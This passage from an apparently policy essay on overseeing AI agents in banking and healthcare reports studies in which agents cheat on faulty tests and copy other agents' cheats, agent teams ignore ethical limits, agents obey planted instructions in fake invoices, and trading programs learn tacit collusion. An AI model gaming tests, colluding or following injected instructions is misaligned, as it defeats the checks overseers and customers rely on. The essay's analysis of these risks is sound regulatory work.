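The wording of the instructions also mattered. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when their instructions mentioned that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, agents that saw an empty team record cheated in 4 of 68 cases. A firm could easily include such a sentence without realising it would do any harm.

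Warnings from honest agents were the most promising remedy. When one agent in a team cheated, 61 of 80 agents also cheated. That number fell to 12 after one warning that the test was faulty, and to 2 after two warnings. But if the cheat was already accepted in the record, most agents cheated despite a warning.

These results come from programming problems with a faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. They also vary by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid notes that another study ranked the companies differently and found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. The experiments are convincing evidence that agents can influence one another, but they don't show how often cheating will spread in a real office.

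Teams of agents can also behave worse when nobody plants a bad example. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 consulting and software tasks. The teams met business goals better but were worse at following rules of conduct. An agent that worked on one narrow part of a task often overlooked the ethical limits on the whole task, and well-behaved agents failed to correct the others.

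*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) suggests that diffusion of responsibility is one cause of this gap. Agents in teams checked less and were more likely to ignore a problem or pass it on. Letting them talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work didn't reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator write a safety specification for the whole team. The researchers tested only Anthropic's Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

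This means a bank can't automatically count a second agent as a second check. Suppose the approving agent misses 10% of errors when it works alone, but 60% when it sees that the first agent has accepted the payment. If the first agent also misses 10% of errors, the pair misses 6% instead of 1%. The approving agent should therefore check the invoice and order without seeing the first agent's verdict. Using a different company's model would help with mistakes peculiar to one model, but a planted instruction might fool both.

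### FINRA's list

FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokerage firms, listed the main risks of AI agents in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. Comparing its list with ordinary security controls shows which risks those controls don't cover.

| Risk on FINRA's list | What security controls can do | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts without human approval | Require approval for payments and other irreversible steps | Reviewers miss errors, especially when they see a recommendation first |
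| The agent exceeds its scope or authority | Block anything outside its permissions | Harmful steps that its permissions allow |
| Its many steps are hard to trace or explain | Give it its own identity and log each step | The log may not explain why the agent took a step |
| It stores, discloses or misuses sensitive data | Restrict which data it can read and where it can send them | Leaks of data it needs for its job |
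| It lacks knowledge of the field | Very little | The firm has to test its competence |
| Badly designed rewards lead to harmful decisions | Detect some of the results and limit the damage | The cause, which usually lies in the model's training |
| It has the usual faults of generative AI, such as false output and bias | Check facts against the firm's records | Most errors of judgement |

Security controls help most with access risks and least when an agent with the right access makes a bad decision, which is the problem validation is meant to address.

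### Managing agents like staff

Defenders of existing frameworks can reply that this is also true of employees. Clerks pay fake invoices, and some steal. Banks give clerks spending limits, require a second signature on large payments and check the accounts, rather than demanding proof that a clerk can never be fooled.

Security teams also have long experience controlling administrator accounts that could do enormous damage. They grant access for an hour at a time, record what the administrator does and revoke access when the work is finished. These controls are easier to apply to agents, because a bank can log every step an agent takes without invading anyone's privacy and can switch the agent off in the middle of a task.

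I find this reply persuasive about limiting damage. A bank that gives an agent broad, permanent access to its systems has made a mistake that its existing rules already warn against, and the bank doesn't need an AI law to correct it.

The comparison with employees is less convincing as a guide to how agents fail. A clerk knows that a stranger who emails her isn't her manager, even if the email is persuasive, but an agent may follow the stranger's instructions. The threat of dismissal or prison can also deter a clerk, but not an agent. The comparison with other automated accounts has a different weakness. If an account only runs the same backup program every night, anything else it does is suspicious. An agent chooses its own steps, so an unusual one may be a clever solution or the start of a serious failure.

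The largest difference between agents and employees is that a firm can run many copies of one agent. Suppose a firm has 50 clerks who each handle 8 invoices a day. If a new kind of fake invoice fools one clerk, 8 payments a day are at risk until someone notices. If the firm replaces the clerks with 50 copies of an agent, a fake invoice that fools one copy will probably fool most of the others, so all 400 daily payments are at risk. The agent might still make fewer mistakes than the clerks in an average month.

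Banks could measure this by sending the same harmless fake invoices to staff and agents, much as they already test whether employees click on suspicious links. They should record how many copies fail on the same invoice as well as the overall failure rate. They should also set a combined spending limit for all the copies. If each of 50 copies could spend up to $50,000 a day, a single email that fooled all of them could cost the bank $2.5 million in a day.

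## Suppliers, shared models and unregulated use

A bank can limit what its invoice agent spends because it controls the account, but it has no control over how the developer trained the model behind the agent, what the developer's tests found, or how many other banks use the same model. The bank's regulator has little more control, because sectoral duties fall on banks, device makers and airlines, and the developer is usually none of these.

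### What firms have to know about their suppliers

Under third-party risk rules, a firm remains responsible for work it outsources. US guidance from 2023 says a bank should investigate a supplier before signing (due diligence), write the rights it needs into the contract, monitor the supplier's work, and plan how it would end the relationship. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) imposes similar duties on financial firms by law and requires them to keep a register of their technology contracts. British firms also remain responsible for due diligence and contingency planning, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

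These steps suit a company that processes a bank's payments. If the bank asks how many payments failed last year, the supplier can look it up. But a bank that rents a language model for its complaints assistant wants to know how often the model overlooks a report of fraud at the end of a long message. The developer probably can't say, because it has never tested the model on that bank's complaints. It may publish a "system card", which describes a new model and gives its results on general tests, such as coding problems. It may not share other things it knows, such as where the training data came from.

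The bank therefore lacks some facts that the developer keeps private and others that nobody has. Disclosure can supply only the private facts, so somebody has to test the finished assistant to learn the rest.

Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports results from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England ran with the FCA. In it, 77% of respondents said they knew their own AI systems in depth, but only 24% said the same of systems they had bought. For bought systems, 81% relied on contracts and vendors' assurances. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. The most common governance difficulty, which 54% of respondents chose, was applying model risk management to vendors' models.

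About 100 firms completed the whole survey, and they reported on themselves, so these figures are rough. The figures also cover narrow models. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the previous edition, found that foundation models made up only 17% of uses. The survey shows that firms know much less about bought systems than about their own, but it doesn't show how much worse the problem is for general-purpose models.

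### What a contract can fix

Hall Render advises health companies to check their contracts with model suppliers for audit rights, control over versions, notice of updates and help after an incident. Notice gives the buyer time to test a replacement, but audit rights are of limited use because the developer's records won't include a test of the model on the bank's complaints.

Small buyers may not get any of these terms. A start-up paying a developer $40,000 a year for a model to summarise patients' records will probably have to accept the standard contract. If the model leaves out an allergy, compensation from the developer might help the start-up survive but would not undo any harm to the patient.

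### A confidential file for the FDA

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests a foundation model master file as a way around developers' secrecy. The developer would send confidential information about its model directly to the FDA. With the developer's permission, a device maker could then refer to the file in its own application without reading it.

Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that the FDA does something similar for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to tell its customers what is in them, but the FDA has to know before it can assess a drug that comes in one.

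According to Hall Render, a file could describe:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- the uses it supports, its known limitations and the ways it fails
- its results on health tests, including results for different groups of patients
- its safety guardrails, the developer's commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available

If 30 device makers use the same model, the FDA could read one file on it instead of 30 incomplete accounts. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that without such a file, device makers have to reproduce information they may not have.

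However, filing would be voluntary, and the FDA asks what would make such files useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose" (quoted by Innolitics). Medical devices are probably a small part of a large developer's business. A frank list of the model's failures could be used as evidence in a lawsuit, and a commitment to announce updates would limit how quickly the developer could change its product. Innolitics thinks a developer might still file to attract device makers. That is plausible if buyers start to favour models with a file, but the first developer would have to file before they do.

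A file also wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its product was safe. The capsule comparison is weakest here because a capsule does the same job in every drug, while a model's behaviour depends on the instructions, data sources and filters that each device maker adds. So, as Wilson Sonsini notes, good results for the model alone are unlikely to establish that a device is competent.

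The FDA would also have to decide what to do if a reviewer learned something from the confidential file that the device maker needed to know, for example that the model often miscalculates doses for patients with kidney disease.

Master files are a good way to deal with supplier secrecy, and the FDA already has a programme to hold them, but they don't help when nobody has run the tests.

### Oversight of critical suppliers

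Financial regulators in Europe can also supervise some suppliers directly. In November 2025, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities published their first list of critical technology providers under DORA, as announced in ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). They started from the registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the 19 companies as cloud, data-centre, network and financial-technology providers. According to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, the list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

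The UK began later, in July 2026, when the Treasury designated Oracle and the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as critical third parties. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The Treasury Committee had wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of the year. With six weeks left, the government had designated the cloud providers but no company that mainly develops AI models.

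There was reason to start with the cloud, because firms' cloud suppliers were more concentrated than their model suppliers. Financial Institutions News' *BoE and FCA report on AI in financial services* reports that in 2024 the three largest suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, but 44% of the model providers. In the 2026 survey, three suppliers held 79% of cloud and computing relationships. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop their own models and sell access to other developers' models through their clouds, so the regime may reach some AI services indirectly.

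Designating OpenAI or Anthropic would help less than the committee might hope, because the British regulators oversee only the resilience of the specific services that matter to the financial system. Their oversight would cover a model that goes offline for six hours on payday, but not one that stays online and gives customers wrong information about their mortgages.

A broader power could come from an amendment that the British government tabled on 19 October to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith's (2026) opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes the clause as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. The developer of a model used by an energy company could count as a critical supplier. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest aim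 of understanding AI security incidents and preventing them from happening again, with detailed rules to follow after consultation.

Smith objects that regulation already slows Britain's access to new models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. That is a real disadvantage, especially for security teams that need the newest models to find flaws before attackers do. But the power would cover the developer itself, which contracts and master files cannot compel to do anything.

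### Many firms, one model

Even if every firm had all the evidence it wanted about its supplier, its review would still stop at its own door.

Suppose 20 banks each have an assistant with a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more assistants fail in the same year is about 1 in 730,000. If all 20 use the same model and the fault lies in that model, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. Each bank's validators would correctly estimate the risk at 1% in either case. The danger of simultaneous failure is visible only when the whole system is reviewed, and no bank is responsible for doing that.

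Real systems fall between these extremes, because banks add different instructions and checks to the same model. Sharing a model also has advantages, because a developer that serves thousands of firms hears about faults sooner than one that serves ten, and a single repair can help all those firms.

Shared suppliers have failed before without any AI model being at fault. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals on the same day. Those crashes were obvious immediately. But if an update to a shared model made assistants at 20 banks slightly worse at noticing fraud reports, each bank might take weeks to find out, and none would know that the other 19 had the same problem.

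Backup plans help with outages but are harder to make for AI than for ordinary computing. A bank that switches its assistant overnight to another developer's model may not have tested that model for the job. If 20 banks choose the same backup developer, it may not have enough computing capacity to serve them all.

### Herding and collusion

Firms can also cause problems collectively even when every model works as intended. Regulators worry most about trading, where many programs might sell at once or learn to keep prices high.

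The evidence on herding is more reassuring than one might expect. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee gave language models a trading game that earlier researchers had used with people. Each trader gets a private clue about an asset's value, sees what previous traders did, and decides what to do.

Suppose the asset is worth either $0 or $100, and each trader's clue is right 70% of the time. If the first trader buys, the price should rise to $70. If the second trader has a discouraging clue, the two clues cancel out, so the second trader should value the asset at $50 and sell. Buying because the first trader bought would be herding.

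Hansen and Lee found that the models made more rational decisions than people and relied mainly on their own information, so AI trading advice might lead to fewer bubbles. But the models followed the crowd when doing so was profitable and they were explicitly told to maximise profit. A trading firm is likely to give them that instruction.

The experiment leaves out the risk of sharing a model. Its traders had separate clues, whereas 20 firms that ask the same model to interpret the same central bank statement may all get the same misreading. If 20 traders follow independent clues that are each right 70% of the time, there is about a 95% chance that most of them are right. If they all follow one such clue, there is a 30% chance that all 20 are wrong, even if none of them copies another.

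Collusion works differently, because each program responds to the others. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, describes a Wharton School simulation in which trading programs that never communicated gradually arrived at manipulated prices by reacting to one another's trades. The underlying research is *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji. Their programs learn by trial and error and can reach this result in two ways. They may learn to trade gently and to punish aggressive trading by trading aggressively themselves. Or they may try an aggressive strategy, lose money through bad luck and never try it again, so they all end up trading gently by mistake.

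A compliance officer who checked one of these programs would find no message to a competitor and no instruction to collude. The programs are narrow models with a stated purpose and a measurable result, which is the kind of AI existing frameworks handle best, yet the frameworks can still miss a risk from them. But the study is a simulation, and real markets have many more participants and much more noise.

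Few firms are currently exposed to either problem through AI agents. In the Bank of England's 2026 survey, 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within a year. 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions on its own. Regulators therefore have some time, and a group of firms and officials that the Bank of England and the FCA set up in 2025 is studying the risk of depending on a few model providers.

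To go further, regulators need to know which firms use which models. DORA's registers would be a good starting point if they recorded the model and version behind each important system. A supervisor who could see that 14 of 20 banks relied on the same model could test that model with one set of market shocks and compare how the 14 banks' systems reacted.

### Advice from general chatbots

Much of the medical and financial advice that AI gives involves no regulated firm. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. MedTech Dive cites a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health. Neither figure shows how many people acted on the answers, and the stakes differ greatly between a question about vitamins and one about suicide.

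These chatbots are currently outside the FDA's purview, even though some models give device-like advice despite instructions not to. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that the chatbots are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI for health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of them whether or not companies market them for health.

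Financial advice has a similar gap. Suppose a 58-year-old British man asks whether to cash in his pension. A financial adviser who told him to do it would need the FCA's authorisation and would have to consider his circumstances. If the advice was bad, he could complain to an ombudsman. He may have none of these protections if he follows a general chatbot's answer.

Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) reports that the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance in July, after the MPs' criticism. 金融界's *英央行发布半年度评估！AI暗藏金融稳定多重风险，FCA称监管陷军备竞赛* (2026), a machine-written news summary and so a weak source, says the review urged checks on whether the rules cover people's use of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The review also reportedly recommended that the FCA assess the risks from AI models in personal finance within three to six months.

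Bringing chatbots fully under sectoral regulation could also do harm. Many people who ask a chatbot about a rash or a debt can't get an appointment or afford an adviser, so their alternative may be a web search or nothing. If developers had to get every medical answer approved, they might make their chatbots refuse all medical questions, even from someone who needs to be told that chest pain is an emergency. A lighter duty might work better. Regulators could require developers of very widely used chatbots to test how the chatbots handle a short list of dangerous situations, publish the results and report serious harm. The duty would apply regardless of what the developer says the chatbot is for.

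### What the laws on developers add

Several new laws apply to developers directly, and the EU's AI Act goes furthest towards closing the supplier gap. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to inform companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities and limitations. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

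The American laws are state laws. The Paypers describes the New York and California laws in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and Morrison Foerster covers the audit requirement in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

| Law | What large developers have to do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document the model for companies that build on it; for the most powerful models, also report serious incidents | Some of the supplier evidence that firms can't get by contract |
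| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Warning of some severe failures |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Faster warning |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Undergo yearly independent audits, starting in 2028 | An outside check on the developer |

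The American laws concentrate on catastrophes. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot wrongly reassured 500 people with chest pain in separate conversations over a year, the harm would probably not qualify.

The information also goes to the wrong agencies for sectoral oversight. California's incident reports go to the state's emergency services office, and European ones go to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, so a medical device reviewer or bank examiner may never see them. If a developer learned that an update had made its model worse at arithmetic, the FDA would want to know because of insulin doses, the OCC because of overdraft fees and the FAA because of fuel calculations. None of the four laws gives all three agencies a right to be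 told.

Even with perfect access to these reports, a sector regulator would lack evidence about the specific product it is reviewing. A bank can learn from the AI Act's documentation that a model handles long messages badly, but somebody still has to send the bank's assistant a long message to find out whether it misses the $60 fraud report at the end.
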